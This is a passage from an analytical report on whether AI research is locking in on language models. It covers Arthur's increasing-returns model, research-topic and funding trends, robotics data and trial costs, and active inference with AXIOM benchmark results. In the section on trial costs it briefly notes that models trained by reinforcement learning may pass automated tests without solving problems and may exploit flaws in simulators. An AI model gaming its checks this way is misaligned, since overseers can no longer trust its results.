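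GPUs can run almost any program, though some run slowly. A chip designed only for transformers could leave out the circuits that provide this flexibility and use the space for more arithmetic units, with memory arranged around the transformer's fixed sequence of steps. Such a chip would make transformers cheaper to run, so a rival approach would need a larger advantage to compete. By Hooker's figures, a company starting to design one would be betting that transformers would still be in demand at least five years later. Lock-in would also become harder to reverse, because a company that gives up on transformers today can use its GPUs for another kind of neural network, but it would have to replace transformer-only chips.

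### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur described how such a process can produce a winner in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) and in its better-known successor, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). One of his examples is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone has a reason to use it, even if the other side would have been just as good or better.

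In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. The value of each technology to a given person is its value to them with no other users, plus a benefit r for every earlier adopter:

value of A = a + r·n_A

value of B = b + r·n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. Take someone who prefers A by a margin d = a − b. This person chooses B if

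b + r·n_B > a + r·n_A

n_B − n_A > d/r

A researcher who prefers A switches to B once B's lead in adopters exceeds d/r, where d is how much more the researcher values A before counting adopters and r is the value each adopter adds. For instance, if a researcher values A at 60 and B at 50, and each adopter adds 0.5, the researcher switches once B leads by more than 10/0.5 = 20 adopters.

| Adopters of A | Adopters of B | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
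|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | A |
| 30 | 40 | 75 | 70 | A |
| 30 | 50 | 75 | 75 | Either |
| 30 | 60 | 75 | 80 | B |

We can now add an equal number of researchers of a second type, who prefer B by a margin of 5 and so switch to A once A leads by more than 10. The two types arrive in random order. At first they all follow their own preference, so each arrival moves A's lead over B up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually A leads by 11 or B leads by 21. From then on, both types choose the leader, and the other technology gains no more adopters.

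The chance that A wins is 21/(21 + 11), or about 66%, and it takes an average of 21 × 11 = 231 choices for one approach to win. A has better odds because its supporters have the stronger preference. Still, B wins about a third of the time, and an observer who knew everyone's preferences but not their order of arrival could not tell which would win.

Small subsidies stop working after lock-in. When A leads by 100, even a researcher who prefers B values A 45 more than B (0.5 × 100 − 5), so a grant worth 20 would not change anyone's choice. When A leads by 200, that difference is 95. A subsidy large enough to work could also overshoot and drive out A, which is why Arthur describes a policy of keeping both in use as balancing on a razor's edge.

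The winner may also be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose technology A is worth 60 to everyone, plus 0.1 for each adopter, and technology B is worth 50, plus 0.5 for each adopter. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next. After 100 adopters, A is worth 70, whereas B would have been worth 100. B is worth more than A when each has more than 25 adopters, but nobody had a reason to choose B first. The crossing scaling curves in the previous section pose the same problem, with compute in place of adopters.

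### Where the analogy with AI research fails

People in Arthur's model choose once and permanently, whereas AI researchers can change direction with their next project and companies can run several approaches at once. The model also leaves out strategic backers. A venture capital firm can pay a team to work on an approach that is far behind, hoping to own a large share of it if it succeeds. But expectations can strengthen lock-in, as Arthur notes, because people who expect an approach to win will choose it before it has pulled ahead.

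The benefit of each further adopter is unlikely to stay constant. The ten-thousandth researcher to work on language models probably adds less than the hundredth, and competes with the others for ideas, jobs and GPUs. Arthur found that two technologies may share the market indefinitely if the benefits of adoption level off.

Work on one approach can also help its rivals. If each adopter of A or B adds r to the value of that approach and a smaller amount, c, to the value of the other, the switching threshold rises from d/r to d/(r − c). In the first example, with c = 0.3, the researcher who prefers A would stick with it until B led by more than 50 adopters, rather than 20.

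This last change matters most for AI, because c differs so much between rivals. A world model built from neural networks can use the GPUs, kernels and programming tools that language-model companies have paid for, while a symbolic search program or a message-passing system can use far fewer of them. Lock-in should therefore be weakest for the rivals whose computations most resemble those of language models, even if their aims are very different.

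### Where researchers have gone

Researchers can look for lock-in by checking whether research is becoming less varied. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) collected 1.84 million papers posted online by August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used software to identify the topics in each abstract. Their measures of diversity included one based on how evenly papers were spread across topics and another that also took account of how different the topics were.

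On both measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier. The broad pattern held under a different definition of an AI paper, a different method of finding topics, and a sample with the same number of papers from each year. Despite its title, the study found clearer evidence that diversification had stopped than that research had narrowed, although the share of topics associated with symbolic methods did fall.

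Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields. In equal samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse than the rest on every measure, and it concentrated on language, computer vision and the computing infrastructure for deep learning. But when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations, allowing for how many papers each published, the difference in diversity between companies and other organisations was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Being at the centre of the field may narrow an organisation's research more than being a company does.

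Those data end before ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The counts for 2025 compare as follows:

| Topic | Papers in 2025 | Share of all 19,800 papers |
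|---|---|---|
| Language models | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models (mostly for generating images and video) | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,202 | 6.1% |
| World models | 40 | 0.2% |

Reinforcement learning has not shrunk, although Arthur's model might suggest that it would. It had 138 papers in 2017, or 5.6% of the total, so it has grown slightly faster than the field. Some of this growth probably comes from developers now using reinforcement learning to train language models. Papers on world models rose from 4 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, which Khanbayov and Kurban treat as a possible early sign of a surge. When they applied their criteria to data from 2022, 27% of the topics they flagged at least tripled within three years, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

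The table's 93-to-1 ratio between language models and world models is only a rough guide, because the numbers depend heavily on how one counts. The language-model and reinforcement-learning figures combine many related keywords, while the world-model figure seems to cover only one, and a paper on world models may be labeled "video generation" instead. A paper can also fall under more than one topic. At ACL, the main conference on language technology, 447 of 4,547 papers in 2025, about a tenth, carried the label "large language models". Yet *LLLMs* (2025), a survey that used a language model to classify papers, found that 75% of ACL papers dealt with language models by late 2024, as did over 30% of a broader sample of online AI papers. A third of the language-model papers in that survey addressed the models' limitations, so working on the leading approach does not always mean promoting it.

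### Money for language models and their rivals

Unlike most rival approaches, language models have a large number of paying customers. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Over the same period its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Both rose roughly tenfold, as one would expect if revenue helps pay for compute and compute helps attract customers. OpenAI has also relied on investors, because it spends more than it earns.

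Investors have nevertheless put large sums into alternatives. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why the AI field’s biggest names are betting billions on ‘world models’* that Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had each raised roughly $1 billion. Li, a professor at Stanford, founded World Labs in 2024 to build models that understand three-dimensional space. Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, is pursuing reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that its founder, David Silver, led much of the work on AlphaGo and argues that systems trained on human writing cannot go far enough beyond what humans know. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion in April 2026, as its law firm, Cooley, confirmed in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). By September, Emulate, a world-model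 company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, was in talks to raise up to $700 million, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*.

AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable together raised about $3.1 billion. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI takes in that much in about eight weeks. VERSES, the best-known active inference company, has raised far less than any of the three.

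The best-funded rivals can afford a training run on the scale of a leading language model, which earlier challengers could not. Goldman puts the price of an H200, a powerful Nvidia GPU, at up to $40,000. At that price, Ineffable's entire $1.1 billion funding round would pay for 27,500 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or salaries. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, 100 days of training would come to roughly 10^26 FLOP. According to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, mentioned in the previous section, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. Renting chips, or using newer ones, would buy more computing for the same money. But these rivals are much less able to pay for the many experiments that come before such a run, or to repeat it every few months.

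Earning the money back may also be harder. According to Goldman, Oliver Cameron, a founder of the world-model company Odyssey, has said that each person using Odyssey 2 through the company's API needs a dedicated H200 chip. Language-model companies can serve many customers from one chip by processing their requests together.

Large funding rounds are also weak evidence that investors have found technical merit. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes report, describes how Silver pitched Ineffable to one venture capital firm in a half-hour video call without slides or a written plan, leaving the firm with more questions than answers. Sequoia and others then invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. About a month later, the company raised a further $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. The valuation had risen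 about 70-fold, and nothing in the report suggests that the technology had improved to match. Some of the later investors had missed the chance to buy into OpenAI or Anthropic early and did not want to miss the next such company.

These investors have mostly backed people who were famous before they founded their companies, such as LeCun, Li and Silver. An approach without a supporter of that standing might struggle to raise a tenth as much. Even so, their investments work against lock-in. In Arthur's model, nobody buys a trailing technology in the hope that it will become the leader, but venture capital firms are in the business of making such bets. Lightspeed and Index Ventures, for example, invested in Ineffable and were also leading the talks with Emulate.

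### Sharing chips and staff with the leader

Rivals do not have to build their own hardware either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs through Google Cloud. The company was founded in November 2025, completed its funding in April 2026 and announced this deal in June. A new company can evidently get a contract for leading chips within months, although it must still get a system working. Companies that already own GPUs could in principle move faster, since switching a GPU from a language model to another neural network requires new software but no new chip. It is uncertain how long that would take on a large scale, because engineers would have to write and tune new kernels and many chips are already in use for customers.

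The sellers of this hardware have an interest in the survival of rival approaches. According to Quartz (2026), Nvidia and Google both invested in Ineffable, with at least $250 million coming from Nvidia's venture arm. Huxiu reports that such companies care less about the price they pay for shares because their investments often come with deals to supply chips or cloud services. Some of the money may therefore return to them as payment for computing. This helps rival approaches get started, but it favours those that run well on GPUs, because Nvidia has much less reason to invest in an approach that needs a different kind of chip.

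Staff move as easily as chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ineffable gave the title of cofounder to six new recruits from backgrounds including Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and a venture capital firm. LeCun spent 12 years at Meta before leaving to start AMI Labs. So large AI companies have trained and paid many of the people who now compete with them. These companies can also hire such people back, or copy an approach once it works.

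The evidence suggests that language models have a large and lasting advantage, but one that other neural networks can overcome much more easily than approaches that cannot use the same chips. Money can reduce a shortage of chips or staff fairly quickly, but a shortage of suitable training data is harder to fix. World models learn largely from video, which Goldman notes is harder to collect, label and train on than the text that language-model developers gathered from the internet.

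## Training data and feedback: why language moved ahead of robotics

Robots lag far behind chatbots, although many leading robot models are transformers and run on the same chips, so hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Language also had more training data and faster feedback. Text already existed in enormous quantities, while someone has to make every recording of a robot's actions. A computer can check an attempt at a programming or maths problem within seconds, but a robot may need minutes for each attempt and wears out as it practises.

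### Where the data comes from

By the time researchers wanted to train large language models, people had spent decades putting text on the internet for other reasons. A language model learns by predicting each next word, and the text already contains the right answer, so one page yields hundreds of training examples. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in 2020, and that the largest models now learn from tens of trillions. It also cites a 2024 estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of accessible, good-quality text.

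Robotics has no such stock. A useful recording pairs the robot's camera images with its motor movements. Traditionally, people make these recordings by teleoperation, steering a robot through a task such as folding a shirt while a computer logs the images and joint positions. The data match the robot exactly, but every hour of recording occupies a robot and a person. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to record, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings prove useful. A training centre in Beijing with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data by September 2026, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026).

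Collecting training data with hand-held grippers is cheaper than using robots. A person does the task with the gripper and records its path. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports training on more than 100,000 hours of such recordings, compared with about 7,200 hours from Xiaomi's own robots. The American company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of real-world data.

### Comparing text with robot data

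Converting text into reading time is one way to compare these amounts. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour.

| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| All accessible text of good quality (300 trillion tokens) | 15 billion |
| Training text of a large language model (taken as 30 trillion tokens) | 1.5 billion |
| Training text of GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 15 million |
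| GEN-1's real-world data | 500,000 |
| Xiaomi's hand-held recordings | 100,000 |

By this measure, a large language model has 3,000 times as much data as GEN-1, and even GPT-3 had 30 times as much. These ratios depend on the unit. If a robot logs seven joint positions ten times a second, and each number counts as a token, half a million hours contain about 126 billion tokens. The large language model then has about 240 times as much data, and the ratio would be smaller still if the count included the camera images.

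But most of those extra numbers add little. A robot arm barely moves in a tenth of a second, and hundreds of recordings may show the same task in the same room. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore compares much of a robot dataset to repeated data, and notes that the benefit of training language models on the same text falls quickly after about four passes.

Robot data is growing quickly. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours for its previous model, GEN-0, in November 2025 and nearly doubled that in about five months. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reports that the Chinese company 黎曼动力 aims to collect a million hours by the end of 2026. The article also cites an estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data worldwide, which must rest on a strict definition, since GEN-1 alone used that much. Matching a language model's 1.5 billion hours by hand would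 take 750,000 people working full-time for a year, though nobody knows whether robots need that much data.

The supply of data also limits language models. Potter reports that their training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A training set of 30 trillion tokens could double only three more times before it included most of the 300 trillion available. This is one reason practice with automatic feedback has become so important to language models.

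### What a trial costs

When a language model learns programming by reinforcement learning, it attempts each problem many times, and its reward depends on whether each attempt passes automated tests. In maths, a computer can compare the final answer with a known one or run a proof checker. These checks need no human judge, though they are imperfect because a model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. But when a robot folds a shirt, a person or another model has to look at the result and decide whether it is good enough.

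Suppose one developer has 1,000 code sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model can safely run programs, and a rival has 1,000 robots. Each sandbox completes a trial in 30 seconds, runs 24 hours a day and costs 5 cents an hour. Each robot takes two minutes to try a task, then waits two more while someone puts the objects back. It works 20 hours a day, costs $40,000 and lasts three years. One attendant, paid $30 an hour, looks after ten robots. These figures exclude the cost of running the AI models.

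| | Code sandboxes | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per day, each | 2,880 | 300 |
| Trials per day, 1,000 units | 2.88 million | 300,000 |
| Cost per day, each | $1.20 | $97 |
| Cost per trial | $0.0004 | $0.32 |

The sandboxes complete about ten times as many trials, but each trial costs nearly 800 times less. For what the robots cost per day, the first developer could rent about 80,000 sandboxes and run about 230 million trials.

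These figures are assumptions, but real robots suggest the range. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, describes a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help. A thousand such robots would make 850,000 attempts a day, within a factor of four of the sandboxes. But that robot had already learned its task, which was easy and didn't require anyone to reset the scene, whereas a robot that is still learning drops things that someone has to pick up.

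The advantage also shrinks as language models take on longer work. A four-hour programming job allows only six trials per sandbox per day, at 20 cents each, not much less than the robot's 32 cents. A developer can still copy a half-finished software project a thousand times and try a different next step in each copy, which nobody can do with a half-folded shirt.

### How quickly different skills improve

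If cheap feedback speeds up progress, skills that computers can check should improve faster than physical ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a partial test. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, METR's formula is

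P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))),

where h is the horizon, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With METR's typical value of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds 50% of the time on 100-minute tasks and 35% on 200-minute tasks.

METR applied this to nine existing benchmarks instead of running new tests. Where it had only one overall score per model, it assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon from that score. On software, maths and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

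The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR estimated this from drivers' reports of how far the car went before they had to take over, converting distance into time. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold.

The levels from 2025 are long out of date, and the difference in slope has several possible causes. Tesla can collect recordings from its customers' cars, so a shortage of driving data probably doesn't explain it. Mistakes on public roads do far more harm than mistakes in a sandbox, which fits the feedback explanation, but drivers' caution also affects when they take over. METR thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure describes Tesla better than self-driving as a whole. A skill can also be advanced even if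 it is improving slowly. Rivière and Denain judge navigation to be the most mature robot skill, with robotaxis and delivery robots already serving paying customers.

METR has very little evidence on robot arms. It collected scores on 18 tasks from RLBench, a simulated benchmark, and used the length of the demonstrations as the human completion time, but drew no conclusion about the trend. METR also warns that researchers can run and score almost any benchmark task cheaply, which makes these tasks easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The true spread between skills may therefore be wider than the benchmarks suggest. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

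### What more data does for robots

Researchers have been looking for scaling laws in robotics for several years. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) drew on 327 papers for the first broad attempt to measure them. Newer experiments use far more data, and most concern vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The Xiaomi team trained versions of a five-billion-parameter VLA model on different shares of 20,000 hours of hand-held recordings. They then gave every version the same further training on robot data and tested it on four household tasks, including putting away shoes and packing a bag, in places that were not in its training data.

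| Hand-held recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

Beyond 2,500 hours, each doubling of the data cut failures by about 19%. If that continued, reaching 99% success would take about 15 more doublings, to roughly 800 million hours. Extrapolating that far from three points is little more than a guess, but it shows why steady improvement with data may not produce a reliable household robot soon.

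Xiaomi's researchers consider data the main bottleneck, because larger models reduced the error in predicted movements less than extra data did. Their success rates support this less clearly. Increasing the model's size fourfold, from 2.6 billion to 10.5 billion parameters, raised success from 61% to 79%, which removed almost the same share of failures as using eight times the data.

Other teams have also found that more data helps. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that LingBot-VLA's performance was still rising at 20,000 hours of real robot data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* fits scaling laws to Generalist AI's 270,000 hours of data and declares that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The scaling laws are weak support for that claim, because if performance keeps rising with more data, then data is still limiting it.

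In controlled experiments reported in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), simply pooling data from different robots often made results worse. Robots differ in their arms, cameras and controls, so the same command can produce different movements. Describing every action by how the robot's hand should move relative to its current position helped. Text doesn't have this problem on the same scale, because a sentence means much the same whichever computer stored it.

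The best robotics results of 2026 are nevertheless impressive. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that Generalist AI's GEN-1 reaches production-level success rates on a range of physical skills, although the company acknowledges that the model does not solve all tasks. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GR00T 2 averaged 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each and 95% after five.

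Robots do much worse when they have to combine skills in new ways. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the Xiaomi model succeeded at 80% of simple tasks, 57% of longer tasks of a kind it had seen in training, and 32% of longer tasks that were new to it. The last figure was still a large advance over the 8% achieved by the previous best model overall. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain also identified transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck for real robots. They found that most demonstrations showed robots doing specific tasks they had trained for in specific settings.

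### Can video and simulators end the shortage?

Many developers hope to replace most robot recordings with video and simulation. People have filmed millions of hours of themselves cooking, cleaning and repairing things, and robots in simulation cannot break.

The strongest evidence that human video helps train robots comes from Nvidia. When the company increased the first-person video used to train GR00T N1.7, an earlier model, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion more than doubled. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company has since recorded a million hours of people at work and published 100,000 of them. GR00T 2, which trained on the published recordings and on robot data, completed 40 of its 50 test tasks at least once without any demonstrations of them. Completing a task once is a low standard, however, and the rise from 71%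 to 95% with four more demonstrations per task suggests that a little task-specific data still helps a great deal.

Ordinary video leaves out information that robots need. O'Shei points out that it does not record joint forces, touch or the limits of a particular robot's motors. Two films of a hand turning a key may look identical even if one lock needs twice the force. Nvidia's recordings include the tracked positions of the head and hands, which makes the movements easier to transfer to a robot, but this position data does not include force either.

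Simulators do contain forces, because programmers write in the physics, and they make it easy to run many trials. Docca reports that Nvidia's software can train thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes a robot that played football in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated play against itself. A thousand simulated robots running at normal speed would complete 140 years of play in 51 days. Self-play alone was not enough, though, as Skild first trained the robot on drills based on human movements.

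A simulator helps only as far as it matches reality. In Go the match is perfect, because the rules define the game completely, so AlphaGo could practise without limit. Rivière and Denain explain that in robotics, simulation transfers more reliably for navigation than for handling objects, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, since a system that practises long enough in a flawed simulator may learn to exploit the flaws. Docca reports progress on cables, cloth and complex robotic hands, which are among the hardest things to simulate.

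Learned simulators, or interactive world models, could save programmers from building each scene by hand. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or software agent can explore at 24 frames a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, compared with a minute at most in Genie 2. That is long enough for an agent to practise finding a kitchen, but a model that learns from video can produce a convincing picture of a cup without getting its weight or grip right. Developers would have to measure those properties on real objects.

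Video and simulation have greatly reduced the robot hours needed for each new skill, and for walking and navigation they may remove most of the data shortage. Handling objects still seems to require data from real robots. Xiaomi used 7,200 hours from its own robots even after collecting 100,000 hours without them, and the most successful systems still combine both kinds of data.

If the data shortage eases, developers will have plenty of computing power to use. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 robotics models that researchers had tested on real objects, and found that in August 2025 the largest used about 1% as much as the largest AI models in other fields. That figure includes the compute used to train any language or vision model inside the robot. Such borrowing is becoming more ambitious, as in *ScaleVLA* (2026). The most compute Epoch found for robot-specific training was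 about 10^23 FLOP. Several of the companies also build much larger models, so they evidently had the chips but no productive way to use more of them on robots. Epoch attributes the gap to scarce data and possibly hardware limits, though it relies on roboticists' opinions for the importance of data.

The compute used to train robot models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch's trend line. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about three years, but a company that already owned the chips and suddenly had enough good data could do it in a single training run.

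## Active inference: method, results and forecasts since 2022

Supporters of active inference claim that it needs far fewer trials to learn than other methods. That could make it valuable to robot developers, who are short of training data, even if it trailed language models at everything else. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London (UCL), developed the approach as a theory of the brain, and two companies, VERSES AI and Stanhope AI, have tried to turn it into products. Active inference is a good test case because its supporters published both a timetable for reaching general intelligence and a direct comparison with reinforcement learning.

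### Variational free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the hidden states of the world (s) and to the observations (o) that each state would produce. After each observation, the agent adjusts its belief about the hidden state, Q(s), to make the variational free energy as small as possible. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, writes this quantity as

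F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o|s)]

P(s) is the belief before the observation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term, complexity, is how much the new belief differs from P(s). The second, accuracy, is the average log-probability of the observation under the new belief. A belief has low free energy if it explains the observation well and differs from P(s) no more than necessary.

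Suppose a slot machine is equally likely to be generous, paying out 80% of the time, or stingy, paying out 10% of the time. The agent plays once and wins. Three possible new beliefs compare as follows (figures are rounded):

| Belief that the machine is generous | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 89% | 0.34 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.88 |

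Keeping the old belief explains the win badly, and near-certainty goes further than one win justifies. The best belief, 89%, is also the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1). The reason becomes clear when we rearrange the formula:

F = −ln P(o) + D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)]

The first part, known as surprise, does not depend on the new belief. A win had a 45% chance, so the surprise is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. The second part is the distance between the agent's belief and the exact answer, so reducing free energy moves the belief closer to that answer.

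The exact answer requires a sum over every possible hidden state, and just 20 yes-or-no unknowns have more than a million combinations. A program can instead search for a belief with low free energy. Other branches of machine learning use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the "evidence lower bound". Active inference differs from them mainly in how it chooses actions.

### Expected free energy

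To choose between plans, the agent estimates the free energy it can expect from each one. Wen's formula for a plan π is, in words and symbols,

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln P(o|C)]

Information gain is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before an observation. C stands for the agent's preferences, which designers express as a probability distribution that gives desirable outcomes a high probability. A distribution with 73% on winning and 27% on losing has the same effect as a reward of one point for a win, since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. Lower values of G are better, so the agent looks for the plan with the highest

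−G(π) = expected reward + expected information gain

Now add a second slot machine that certainly pays out half the time, and suppose the agent has not yet played either machine.

| | Known machine | Unknown machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.28 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The agent tries the unknown machine, although it expects a slightly smaller reward from it. Its drive to explore fades as it learns. If it loses, its belief that the machine is generous drops to 18%, the machine's total falls to 0.41, and the agent moves to the known machine. If it wins, the expected reward rises to 0.72 and the agent stays.

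Designers still have to decide how much weight to give information relative to reward. If a win earned ten points instead of one, the totals would be 5.00 and 4.78, and the agent would never try the unknown machine.

An agent that maximizes only reward will also explore if it plans far enough ahead. With two plays left, using the known machine twice earns 1.00 on average. Trying the unknown machine first, and switching to the known one only after a loss, earns 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 1.05. With one play left, information is useless, so this agent plays the known machine, while the active inference agent still prefers the unknown one. The information term thus produces exploration without long-range planning, but some of that exploration has no benefit.

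### The number of possible plans

A shortcut is attractive because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. In Gold, one of the games that VERSES used to test its AXIOM system, an agent with 5 possible actions at each of 32 steps has 5^32, or about 2×10^22, possible plans. According to *AXIOM* (2025), evaluating 512 plans took about half a second on an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip. At that rate, evaluating every plan for a single move would take about 770 billion years. An agent that also prepared for two possible observations after each action would have to consider 10^32 branches.

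AXIOM therefore scores a sample of 512 plans, each covering the next 32 steps. It keeps a probability for every action at each step, and draws some plans from these probabilities and others at random. It adds the best plan from the previous step and a few that repeat one action throughout. After scoring, it shifts the probabilities towards the actions in the top 10% of plans. It then carries out only the first action of the best plan and starts again.

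Sampling can miss a good plan that depends on an unusual sequence of actions. That didn't seem to matter in these games, since AXIOM scored about as well with 64 plans as with 512, but harder games might need a much more thorough search. Other AI methods face the same problem. Go has far too many possible continuations to check, so AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the promising ones.

### How AXIOM learns a game

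AXIOM learns from the pixels on the screen, using four mixture models. A mixture model explains data as coming from several clusters, each with its own typical values. In Explode, one of the test games, the player moves a bucket to catch falling bombs, and the four models divide the work like this:

- The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects by colour and position. It finds the bucket, the bombs and the figure dropping them.
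- The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that whatever AXIOM learns about one bomb applies to the next.
- The transition mixture model builds a library of simple movements, such as falling or sliding left. Each is a linear formula that turns an object's current state into its next one.
- The recurrent mixture model predicts which movement and what reward will come next, based on the object's position and speed, the nearest other object and the player's action. It can learn, for example, that a bomb touching the bucket earns a point.

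Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce an error and often revisits old data. AXIOM handles each frame once. Most of its updates are direct calculations on stored counts and averages, of the form

new value = (1 − ρ) × old value + ρ × value implied by the latest data and the prior,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it learns.

The models also change size. AXIOM adds a cluster when no existing one explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 steps, it tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model and keeps a merge if predictions of rewards and movements get no worse. Merging turns separate events into general rules. For example, after missing a ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, AXIOM can infer that a miss anywhere along the bottom loses a point.

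### AXIOM's results

The AXIOM team built Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple games with single-coloured shapes and two to five actions. Several resemble arcade games such as Pong and Breakout. The team compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks, and BBF, a reinforcement learning system that has no world model and is known for learning from little data. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn a game from scratch. The table gives the total reward over those steps, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

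| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

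The standard version of AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for first in two. It did worse than both rivals in Cross and Drive, although *AXIOM* describes its rewards as higher or on par in every game. The system's lead over DreamerV3 in Impact is small compared with the variation between runs, but its margins in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large and convincing.

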